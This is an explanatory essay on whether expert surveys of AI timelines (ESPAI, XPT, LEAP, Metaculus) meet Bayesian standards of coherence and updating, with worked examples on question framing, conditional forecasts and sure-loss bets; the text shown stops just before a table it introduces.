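# Are Expert Forecasts of AI Timelines Consistent with Bayesian Updating?

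## What Bayesian updating asks of a timeline forecast

Expert surveys are one of the main tools for estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability. The surveys ask for probabilities or dates, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. A probability forecast is the probability someone assigns to an event, usually by a given date. A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some milestone. Survey organisers have put nearly the same questions to AI researchers several times since 2016, so earlier and later answers can be compared. The usual standard for the comparison comes from Bayesian epistemology, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities. It has rules for how a person's probabilities should fit together at one moment and a rule for how they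 should change with new evidence.

Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance that some milestone arrives by 2030, and a year later gives 25%. Whether the change is rational depends on what she learned in between, and on how strongly she would have said beforehand that such information bore on the milestone. A fair comparison also requires the same person, the same milestone, and wording that she understood the same way both times.

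### Reading a timeline forecast

Write T for the date on which the milestone arrives. A timeline forecast is then a curve, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), which gives for every date t the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. Statisticians call this a cumulative distribution. It can rise or stay flat as t moves into the future, but it can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2040. Suppose that in the first year the researcher's curve passes through these (invented) points:

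| By the end of | Probability that the milestone has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% |
| 2035 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2045 | 50% |
| 2060 | 70% |
| 2100 | 85% |

The height of the curve at a given date is the probability that the milestone arrives by then, such as 40% by 2040. The probability for a stretch of time is the difference between the heights at its start and end, so the 2030s get 40% − 5% = 35%. The median date is where the curve reaches 50%, here 2045. The last 15% covers dates after 2100 and the possibility that the milestone never arrives. If a forecaster is doubtful enough, the curve levels off below 50% and has no median date.

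Readers can infer little about the rest of the curve from the median. A second forecaster could also have a median of 2045 but give 25% by 2030, if she thinks the milestone will come either very soon or after a long delay. So the researcher could move from 5% to 25% for 2030 without changing her median, and anyone who saw only the medians would conclude that she had not changed her mind.

Survey designers ask for forecasts in two ways. In fixed-years questions, they give a date and ask for the probability. In fixed-probabilities questions, they give a probability, such as 50%, and ask for the date. Someone with a definite curve in mind would use the same curve to answer both.

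### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule for change is easiest to use with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Let M be the claim that the milestone arrives by 2030 and E the evidence. Then

P(M | E) / P(not M | E) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | not M)]

where the upright bar means "given". In words, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if M is true than if M is false. Conditionalisation is the instruction to adopt the left-hand side as one's actual new odds on learning E.

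To move from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 1 to 3, the researcher has to multiply her odds by 19/3, or about 6.3. Her change is a correct update if her earlier beliefs made what she learned about 6.3 times as probable given that the milestone arrives by 2030 as given that it does not. Three results with a likelihood ratio of 1.85 each would also be enough, provided that they are independent of one another given either outcome.

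The news might have been that an AI system passed a hard engineering test. In the first year, the forecaster gave the milestone a 5% chance of arriving by 2030. She thought a pass within twelve months was 95% likely if the milestone was coming by 2030, and 15% likely if it was not. In 2,000 possible futures that match her probabilities, the milestone arrives by 2030 in 100, and 95 of those include the pass. It does not arrive by then in the other 1,900, and 285 of those include the pass. The pass therefore occurs in 380 futures, and the milestone arrives by 2030 in 95 of them, or exactly 25%.

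A colleague who also started at 5% might think that engineering tests are a poor guide to real work and that a pass was 60% likely even without the milestone. The likelihood ratio is then 95/60, or about 1.6, and the same news raises his forecast only to about 8%. Both forecasters have followed Bayes' rule. They already disagreed about how likely a pass was, but this didn't show in their matching forecasts of 5%.

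An outsider who sees only survey answers of 5% and then 25% does not know what the researcher thought a pass would mean. To show that she updated incorrectly, a critic needs either a conditional forecast from the first year (her probability for the milestone given a pass) or a good argument that nothing in the intervening year could plausibly have a likelihood ratio near 6.3.

### Coherent, well updated, accurate

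People who call a forecast irrational may have any of three complaints in mind, and the evidence for each is different.

A forecaster is coherent if the probabilities she holds at one time follow the rules of probability. If she gives an event an 80% chance of happening, she must give it a 20% chance of not happening, and her probability that it happens by 2040 must be at least her probability that it happens by 2030. One set of answers is enough to check coherence.

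Conditionalisation links a person's probabilities at two different times. The researcher's answers could be coherent in each year, and the step between them could still be a mistake. If she had held her colleague's view of engineering tests and gone to 25% anyway, with no other news, she would have overreacted, but the error would not be visible in either year's answers alone. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that the axioms of probability connect only probabilities that a person holds at the same time, and that the rule for revising them is a further commitment.

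Accuracy is how close a forecast comes to what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

A coherent forecaster can be less accurate than an incoherent one. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance that the milestone arrives by 2030 and a 99% chance that it doesn't, while another gives 90% and 15%. The first person's probabilities add up to 100%, as coherence requires, and the second person's add up to 105%. If the milestone arrives in 2028, the first person's Brier score for arrival by 2030 is 0.99² = 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, while the second person's is 0.01.

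Coherence still matters for accuracy. Subtracting 2.5 percentage points from each of the second forecaster's numbers gives 87.5% and 12.5%. The sum of the two squared errors then falls from 0.0325 to 0.0313 if the milestone arrives, and from 1.5325 to 1.5313 if it does not. The correction improves accuracy slightly in both cases, but it would not have brought the first forecaster close to the truth.

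A single outcome is also weak evidence about whether someone updated correctly. If the researcher correctly updates to 25% and 2030 passes without the milestone, that doesn't show she made a mistake, because events to which she gives 25% should fail to happen three times in four.

### Why conditionalise at all?

The older of the two main arguments for Bayesian updating is about betting. David Lewis devised it in the 1970s but never published it. It shows that someone who plans to revise their beliefs in any other way can be led into a series of bets, some made before the evidence arrives and some after, that together lose money whatever happens. Several philosophers, including Hacking, have rejected the argument, and Brian Skyrms has defended it. It applies only to people who have settled in advance how they will respond to each possible piece of evidence, which hardly anyone who fills in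 a questionnaire about AI has done.

The other argument is about expected accuracy. Before the engineering test, the researcher can ask which plan for revising her forecast has the best expected Brier score under her current probabilities. She puts the probability of a pass at 19% (380 futures in 2,000). If there is no pass, conditionalisation lowers her forecast to 0.3%.

| Plan | Forecast after a pass | Forecast after no pass | Expected Brier score |
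|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the test | 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| Move too little | 10% | 0.3% | 0.0424 |
| Conditionalise | 25% | 0.3% | 0.0381 |
| Move too much | 50% | 0.3% | 0.0500 |

Conditionalisation has the lowest expected score, and with the Brier score this holds for any starting probabilities. The last row shows that someone who doubles the correct response to a pass expects to do worse than if she had ignored the test. These expectations all rest on her own first-year probabilities. If she was wrong about what a pass means, conditionalising will carry that error into her new probabilities.

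Both arguments take it that the evidence is something she becomes certain of. Often it is not. She may have heard about the pass from a company's press release and put only 60% on its being genuine. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, which weights the two conditional probabilities by the new probability of the evidence:

new P(M) = old P(M | E) × new P(E) + old P(M | not E) × new P(not E)

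Her numbers give 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.003 × 0.4, or about 15%. If that press release was her only evidence, 25% was too high.

Jeffrey's wider position, radical probabilism, holds that no facts are ever known for certain. It allows a forecaster to revise a probability even when she cannot write down the evidence as a statement E. An afternoon with a new system may change a researcher's sense of how close the milestone is without her being able to say which observation changed it. Jeffrey's rule is not the only one that protects her from a sure loss, so her move from 5% to 25% is not irrational just because she cannot name the evidence for it. One limit is that she should not have been able to predict in the first year that her forecast would rise, because she should then have raised it already.

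### Where the forecasts come from

Whether we can apply these standards depends on who made the forecasts, what form the forecasts took, and whether the same people forecast again. Four sources supply most of the data.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its methodology *FAQ* describes the questions as almost entirely identical from round to round. The organisers invite every author they can reach who recently published at leading AI venues, two venues at first and six since 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 738 participants in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The fourth round took place in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives 19,874 invitations,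 2,052 replies and 1,580 respondents in the analysis for that round.

On questions about timing, each ESPAI participant gives three pairs of a year and a probability. A random half gets fixed-years questions, usually for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half gets fixed-probabilities questions for 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve from the gamma family to each person's three points and average the curves. This makes coherence harder to check, because a gamma curve never falls and so smooths over contradictions in the raw answers. The curve also always climbs towards 100%, so it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never arrive. Each round draws a new sample, and although some people have presumably answered more than once, the headline figures do not track individuals. Only a partial panel of repeat respondents exists, from two 2022 papers,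 one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Stein-Perlman and Grace, which linked some respondents to their own answers from 2016.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022. The 169 participants were either experts or superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-stage process of deliberation, with incentives both to predict accurately and to write persuasive reasons. Participants could therefore respond to each other's arguments, unlike ESPAI's respondents. However, four months is a short time in which to observe how forecasters react to events in AI itself.

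The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute has run since June 2025, is the source best suited to studying updating. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys in which a standing panel answers five or six questions about once a month. The first three surveys included 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panellists give a probability for some questions, a single best estimate for others, and quantiles for the rest, typically the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They see in advance how the organisers will decide each outcome, and they can win prizes under proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected reward for reporting what they believe. ESPAI, by contrast,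 pays people for taking part, whatever they answer.

A standing panel still loses people. Murphy and colleagues record a 23% fall in completed expert surveys between the first wave and the second. The panel is surveyed monthly, but most waves ask new questions. The first repeat of an old question came in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, nine months after the original. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters completed both waves. The eighth wave also asked about artificial general intelligence in two steps, first for the probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that it exists, then for the year in which this happens if it does. The second step gives a median conditional on arrival before 2100, not the median of the whole curve. On the invented curve above, the overall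 median is 2045 and 85% of the probability lies before 2100, so the conditional median is the date at which the curve reaches 42.5%, about 2041.

Metaculus is a public forecasting website. Anyone with an account can enter a probability on a yes-or-no question, or a distribution over dates on a question about timing, and can change the entry at any time while the question is open. The site combines the entries into a community forecast, which *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) describes as under continuous adjustment. Metaculus has no survey rounds or fixed panel, so people can join a question, forget about it or come back months later. When the community forecast moves, it may be partly because forecasters changed their minds and partly because different people are forecasting.

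## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

To judge whether a forecaster changed her mind between two surveys, we need to know how much the wording of the questions affected her answers. If two wordings should get the same number but don't, switching from one to the other between surveys will make it look as if people revised their forecasts when they didn't. Several survey organisers have put alternative wordings to similar people, so we can estimate how large this effect is.

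### Asking for a probability or asking for a date

ESPAI randomly assigns each participant either fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions for the whole survey, which makes it an experiment on wording. The two groups should hold much the same beliefs, so their answers should trace the same curve, apart from sampling noise. Because no one answers in both formats, the data can't show whether any one person's answers are inconsistent across them. A difference between the groups beyond sampling noise still shows that at least some people's answers depend on the format.

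In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) call the two formats logically equivalent but report that respondents to the first round, in 2016, did not treat them that way. The format affected answers to every prediction question, and in the pilot studies too. It affected answers again in 2023, when one question asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. After fitting and averaging curves, Grace and colleagues found that the half asked for probabilities at fixed years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years, while the half asked for years at fixed probabilities reached it after 17.

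That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined HLMI forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If the organisers had used only fixed-years questions in one round and only fixed-probabilities questions in the next, the change of format alone could have produced a shift that large. They avoid this by using both formats in every round and weighting them equally.

The raw answers show the effect without any curve fitting. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the 2023 medians for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

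| Milestone | Median answers when asked for a date | Median answers when asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

People asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing answered 20 years, while people asked for the probability that it would exist within 20 years answered 30%. A Bayesian would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 to move from 30% to 50%, so the question format shifted the forecast as much as a fairly informative piece of evidence would.

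For FAOL, one half placed 10% at 40 years and 50% at 70 years, while the other half gave 10% for 50 years. A single curve could pass through both 10% at 50 years and 50% at 70 years if it rose steeply in between, so those two figures don't by themselves show an effect of the format. The two halves are directly comparable at 10%, where their answers differ by 10 years. At the median, then, the format mattered less for FAOL than for HLMI, where it doubled the waiting time.

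Adamczewski also gives the answers at the 15th and 85th percentiles, which allow the same comparison for optimists and sceptics. About 15% of people in each format gave FAOL at least a 10% chance within ten years, so the most optimistic show no gap for that milestone. For HLMI, the most optimistic 15% put a 50% chance at 7 years or sooner in one format and 10 in the other. About 85% of people gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years when they chose the date, but within 40 years when they chose the probability. These percentiles are rough because many respondents give round numbers, but the effect seems to grow with scepticism about the milestone.

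The wording also affects forecasts of less remote milestones. ESPAI asked when machines could fully take over the job of a retail salesperson. Among people asked for the year by which this would have a 50% chance of happening, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Among people asked for the probability by 2043, the median answer was 50%, which implies a 50% date of 2043 or later for about half of them. Their median answer for 2073 was 90%, but at least 85% of the people asked for a 90% date chose an earlier year.

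Results were more mixed in a May 2024 survey on a different subject. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) used both formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it feels like something to be that system. The researchers who gave probabilities had medians of 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Those who gave dates chose 2030 for 10%, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. The answers for 2100, 70% and 90%, differ in the same direction as in ESPAI. The answers for 2034 may differ in the opposite direction, since a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives about 18%, compared with 25%. Dreksler and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats in the medians of those curves (p = 0.88), but two sets of curves can have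 similar medians and still disagree about 2100.

Nobody has shown which format produces more accurate forecasts about AI. Grace and colleagues say in both their 2016 and 2023 papers that they do not know, so they average the two. In research on other subjects, people seem to be less overconfident when they judge the probability of a given range than when they produce a range themselves, but fixed-probabilities questions may be more reliable for identifying skilled forecasters.

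Fixed-years questions are better for testing updates if they name a calendar year. Two answers from the same person then give probabilities for the same event, so we can calculate how much her odds changed. If we instead ask for the year by which she gives a 50% probability, and her answer moves from 2060 to 2047, we know her current probability for 2047 but not her earlier one. Without more of her earlier forecast, we can't calculate the likelihood ratio that would justify the change.

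ESPAI's fixed-years questions ask about a number of years from the date of the survey, so, as Adamczewski points out, each round asks about different calendar years. "Within 20 years" meant by 2042 in the 2022 survey and by 2043 in the 2023 survey. A person who answered 30% both times had moved her timeline slightly later, though her answers look unchanged.

The definition of the event has to stay the same too. ESPAI asks when a task will be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another survey of machine-learning researchers, used both formats but asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public". A task can be feasible for years before anyone does it and announces it, so a researcher with the same beliefs should give later dates in that survey than in ESPAI. Its fixed-years questions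 also used 1, 5 and 10 years, while ESPAI mostly uses 10, 20 and 50, so the two surveys share only the ten-year question.

### Percentages and odds

Forecasts for the near future often involve very small probabilities, and for these the form of the answer can matter far more. Evidence for this comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside XPT, which asked 912 college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The tournament's superforecasters gave 1% and 0.38% on the same questions, and its experts gave 6% and 3%.

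In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. Participants then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

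To justify a fall from 5% to 1 in 15 million by Bayes' rule, a person would need evidence about 790,000 times more likely if humanity survives the century than if it doesn't. The follow-up gave people examples of unlikely events, which are not evidence about whether humanity will survive. So at least one of the two medians, and perhaps both, is a poor measure of what the respondents believed.

Other surveys have also found the 5% figure. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a study of 395 people in the United States, found medians of 1% for extinction within 50 years, 5% within 100 years and 20% within 500. This agreement shows that the percentage format gives repeatable answers, but not that the answers reflect what people believe. If people answering in percentages tend to choose familiar numbers such as 1, 5 and 20, a second sample will tend to choose them too.

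The follow-up changed both the form of the answer and the examples shown before it, so we cannot tell which caused the effect. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader expected the effect to persist even with minimal examples, because people mostly hear odds used for lotteries and other remote chances, and percentages used for elections. Another suspected the examples, and proposed asking for percentages after showing the same tiny probabilities, and for odds after showing ordinary ones such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die. A full experiment would test each form of answer with each set of examples.

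It is also uncertain how far this effect carries over to experts. One employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed views on the questions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public is so large that one a thousand times smaller could still change an expert's answer by a factor of several hundred. Until someone runs the test on experts, comparisons over time should use surveys with the same answer format and the same examples.

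### Forecasting a vote

The first wave of LEAP, in the summer of 2025, included a question about the general pace of AI progress. Panellists read descriptions of three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The moderate scenario lies in between. Panellists then forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

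The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The LEAP report and a forum post announcing it presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects Joe Biden to get 55% of the national vote might give him a 70% or 90% chance of winning. Bouchard also gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, whatever the chance of an eruption is today.

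titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked through the consequences and found that the report had run together three different questions. The table follows that analysis, with slightly simplified numbers. It takes a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks "rapid" is 90% likely to be the panel's most common choice if progress really is rapid, and 20% likely if it is not. She also expects 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second.

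| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress by the end of 2030? | 23% |
| How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36% |
| What percentage of panellists will choose "rapid"? | 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35% |

LEAP asked the last of these questions. Her best answer is 35% only because LEAP scores answers by squared error, which rewards giving the average of the possible outcomes. If LEAP used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

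We can also work backwards from the published figure of 23%. If an expert with the same view of the panel predicted that 23% would choose "rapid", her own probability of rapid progress would be about 5%. If she thought the panel more reliable, with 95% choosing "rapid" when it was true and 5% when it was not, her probability would be 20%. If she had misread the question and given her own probability, it would be 23%. At least one panellist, a superforecaster named David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread the question, and nobody knows how many others did.

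The institute defended the design. According to titotal, its team wanted to be able to check the panel's accuracy, and the organisers could not objectively score answers to the direct question because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. One of the report's authors told Bouchard that asking people to predict the vote lets the organisers offer incentives for accuracy. Ezra Karger of the institute argued that a panel's judgement is more trustworthy than an individual's. Even a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can say something useful about how his peers will vote. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted this.

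Scoring is a good reason to ask about the panel's vote, but not to leave out the direct question about each scenario's probability. As titotal observes, a forecaster may predict that half the panel will vote "rapid" because she gives rapid progress a 50% chance and trusts the panel, or because she thinks panellists will vote at random. If the institute repeats the question and the average rises to 35%, it won't be able to tell from that whether the experts have changed their minds about AI or about one another. titotal suggested asking for the probability of each scenario directly and adding one or two questions about the panel's vote for scoring. The direct answers would be probabilities, to which Bayes' rule applies, although people could still disagree in 2030 about which scenario had come true.

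By December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the forum post to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The correction does not address Bouchard's other complaint. The slow scenario already includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and there is no option for a world in which AI barely improves. Bouchard suspected that calling this scenario slow would raise people's estimates of progress. The report's author replied that the scenarios were never meant to cover the extremes, and that "best matching" lets people choose "slow" for anything slower. Some panellists had said that the slow scenario had already happened. Only a second version of the question, with a lower starting point, would show whether Bouchard is right. The author said that LEAP was testing framing and would publish more about the tests.

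### A date that comes with a condition

LEAP's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) also depends on what panellists will say, but it asks for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI here as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

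The median expert gave this event an 80% chance. The date question then told panellists to suppose that it happens, and the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. As these dates assume arrival before 2100, the overall probability for each date is the product of the two answers:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050 | before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
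|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 gives an overall 50% date of about 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their answers imply a roughly 40% chance by 2047.

These products are only approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians taken separately across the panel, and the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other. Three invented panellists show how far off the product can be:

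| Panellist | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 80% | 79% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The medians of the two answers multiply to 40%, but the median of the panellists' individual products is 20%. If the same answers were paired differently, that median could also be above 40%. Multiplying each panellist's own two answers before taking the median avoids this error.

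A conditional date can also mislead readers about how a forecast has changed. Suppose a panellist first gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100, then raises these to 42% and 90%. She now thinks AGI is more likely by both dates. But her probability for 2050, conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, has fallen from 50% to 47%, so her conditional median moves from 2050 to a later year. A reader who saw only that median would conclude that she had become more sceptical. To test her updating, we need both answers from both surveys.

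### Why the answers differ

Anchoring is a common explanation for effects like these. People start from a number in front of them and adjust it too little. The extinction survey fits this well, since its respondents saw a list with several tiny probabilities just before giving tiny probabilities of their own. However, the change to odds may have had the same effect without the list. Anchoring is harder to see in ESPAI. If people took the three dates in a fixed-years question as a cue for a low, a middling and a high probability, the FAOL medians would be spread over the scale, but they are 0%, 2% and 10%.

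Another possibility is that people do not like to name very distant dates. Someone who thinks a milestone is centuries away can express this with a low percentage for the next 50 years. If asked for a number of years instead, she has to write down a figure such as 400, and may settle for 100. If this were common, we would expect the HLMI gap to be wider among sceptics, and it is. It can't be true of everyone, because a few people wrote numbers large enough to bring the mean answer for a 90% chance of FAOL to about a million years.

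Fixed-probabilities questions are a more serious problem for people who think the milestone may never arrive. If a person gives "never" a 25% chance, her probability that the milestone will arrive by any given date can't exceed 75%, so she has no 90% date. Dreksler and colleagues did not let people answer "never" in that format. They suggest that this may have made the dates too early, and their data support this. When they asked separately, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience. At least half of the public therefore had no 90% date, yet the median 90% date was 2075. In the fixed-years format, the public gave a median probability of only 60% for 2100.

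Neither account explains the answers about retail salespeople, whose work most people expected to be automated within a few decades. Part of the explanation may be that a timeline flattens out near the top, where a small error in probability produces a large difference in dates. If a person's true curve reaches 90% in 2045 and 97% in 2073, rounding the 97% down to 90% changes her probability by only 7 points but makes her 90% date appear 28 years later.

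The last explanation is that people interpret the event differently. This could help explain the gap of almost 70 years between the 2023 forecasts for HLMI and FAOL, because the two events are described differently. It cannot explain the difference between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, because both halves of ESPAI read the same definitions. LEAP has direct evidence of such confusion. Its organisers dropped a question about students' use of AI from their analysis because so many people had misinterpreted it, and some panellists thought that a scenario for 2030 had already come true in 2025. Two experts who both answer 30% may be forecasting different events, and the same expert may interpret the question differently when she answers it again a year later.

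## Checking one set of answers for contradictions

A forecaster whose answers break the rules of probability may have made a mistake, or she may have no settled belief about the question. Four rules are enough to detect most cases, starting with the one that needs the fewest answers. All four are valid checks only if she understood each question as intended.

### Four rules

The rule about dates needs only two answers about one milestone. If s is an earlier date than t, then

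P(T ≤ s) ≤ P(T ≤ t)

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that AI reaches a milestone by 2035 and a 20% chance that it does so by 2040 has contradicted themselves, because the probability can't fall as the deadline gets later. When a question fixes the probabilities and asks for dates, the equivalent mistake is giving a 50% date that comes before the 10% date.

The probabilities of outcomes that exclude one another can total at most 100%, and must total exactly 100% if the outcomes cover every possibility. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to arrival before 2035, 45% to arrival between 2035 and 2050, and 30% to arrival after 2050 or never. These probabilities add up to 115%, even though each looks reasonable alone.

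The implication rule says that if A cannot happen without B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). A machine that can do everything a surgeon does can remove an appendix, so nobody should give a 20% chance to a machine that can do everything a surgeon does by 2040 and a 15% chance to one that can remove an appendix by then. The rule about dates is a special case, because arrival by 2035 implies arrival by 2040. When the events differ in more than their dates, the critic has to show that one implies the other, and most disputes are about that step.

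The last rule applies to conditional forecasts. For a milestone M and a condition S,

P(M) = P(S) × P(M | S) + P(not S) × P(M | not S)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that governments halt the largest AI training runs before 2030. She gives the milestone a 10% chance by 2040 if they do and 45% if they don't. Her overall forecast for 2040 should be 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 38%. If she says 30%, she has weighted the two cases wrongly. If she says 50%, the contradiction is worse, because no probability of a halt could produce an overall forecast higher than both conditional ones.

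People usually answer in round numbers, so a discrepancy of a point or two means little.

### A pair of bets that must lose

A forecaster who gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 but only a 20% chance by the end of 2040 would accept a pair of bets that is certain to lose her money. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if the milestone arrives by the end of 2035, and another pays 1 if it arrives by the end of 2040. She considers 0.30 a fair price for the first and 0.20 a fair price for the second. A bookmaker sells her the 2035 ticket for 0.30 and buys the 2040 ticket from her for 0.20, which leaves her down 0.10. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2035, she collects 1 and owes 1, so she stays down 0.10. If it arrives between 2036 and 2040, she owes 1 and collects nothing, so she is down 1.10. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2040, neither ticket pays and she is still down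 0.10.

| The milestone arrives | She collects on the 2035 ticket | She pays out on the 2040 ticket | Her overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2035 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| From 2036 to 2040 | 0 | 1 | −1.10 |
| Later or never | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

She loses at least 0.10 in every case, so the two prices cannot both be fair. This conclusion requires no knowledge of AI, and it holds even though few researchers would take these bets. The guaranteed loss also measures the size of the contradiction. If she had said 21% and 20%, the guaranteed loss would have been 0.01.

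Breaking the other rules also exposes a forecaster to bets that are certain to lose money. The forecaster whose probabilities added up to 115% would pay 1.15 for three tickets, exactly one of which will pay 1, and so would lose 0.15.

### Repairing the forecast

If the forecaster isn't available to correct herself, we can look for the coherent pair of probabilities closest to hers. The least-squares repair chooses p for 2035 and q for 2040 to minimise (p − 0.30)² + (q − 0.20)², subject to p ≤ q. This gives 25% for both years, the average of her two numbers. The table compares the total squared error of her original forecast and the repaired one.

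| The milestone arrives | Error of 30% and 20% | Error of 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2035 | 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.130 | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 |
| From 2036 to 2040 | 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.730 | 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625 |
| Later or never | 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.130 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 |

The repair does better in all three outcomes. Each forecast can be plotted as a point, with the probability for 2035 on the horizontal axis and the probability for 2040 on the vertical. The three outcomes are the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The forecaster's point lies just outside the triangle, and the repair moves it to the nearest point in the triangle, (0.25, 0.25). This move brings it closer to every point in the triangle, including the corners, and reduces the squared error by at least the square of the distance moved, which is 0.05²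 + 0.05² = 0.005.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any list of probabilities that breaks the rules, some coherent list has a lower total squared error in every possible outcome. He also showed that no other list beats a coherent one in every outcome. Predd and colleagues showed in 2009 that the same holds for other continuous proper scoring rules, not only squared error.

Coherence does not guarantee accuracy. The theorem shows only that some coherent forecast beats the incoherent one. If the milestone arrives in 2034, a coherent forecast of 1% by 2035 and 2% by 2040 does worse than an incoherent forecast of 30% and 20%.

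The repaired forecast may still not be sensible. Giving 25% for both dates implies no chance of arrival between 2036 and 2040, which hardly anyone believes. The repair also treats both answers as equally reliable. If the forecaster meant to type 40% for 2040, the right correction is 30% and 40%, which only she can provide.

### Every task and every occupation

The best-known apparent contradiction in expert timelines involves the implication rule. HLMI covers every task, and FAOL covers every occupation. If occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. FAOL should then come no later than HLMI, and forecasters should give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI by any date.

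The answers run the other way. The 2023 figures below come from Grace and colleagues, and those for late 2024 from Portfolio.hu.

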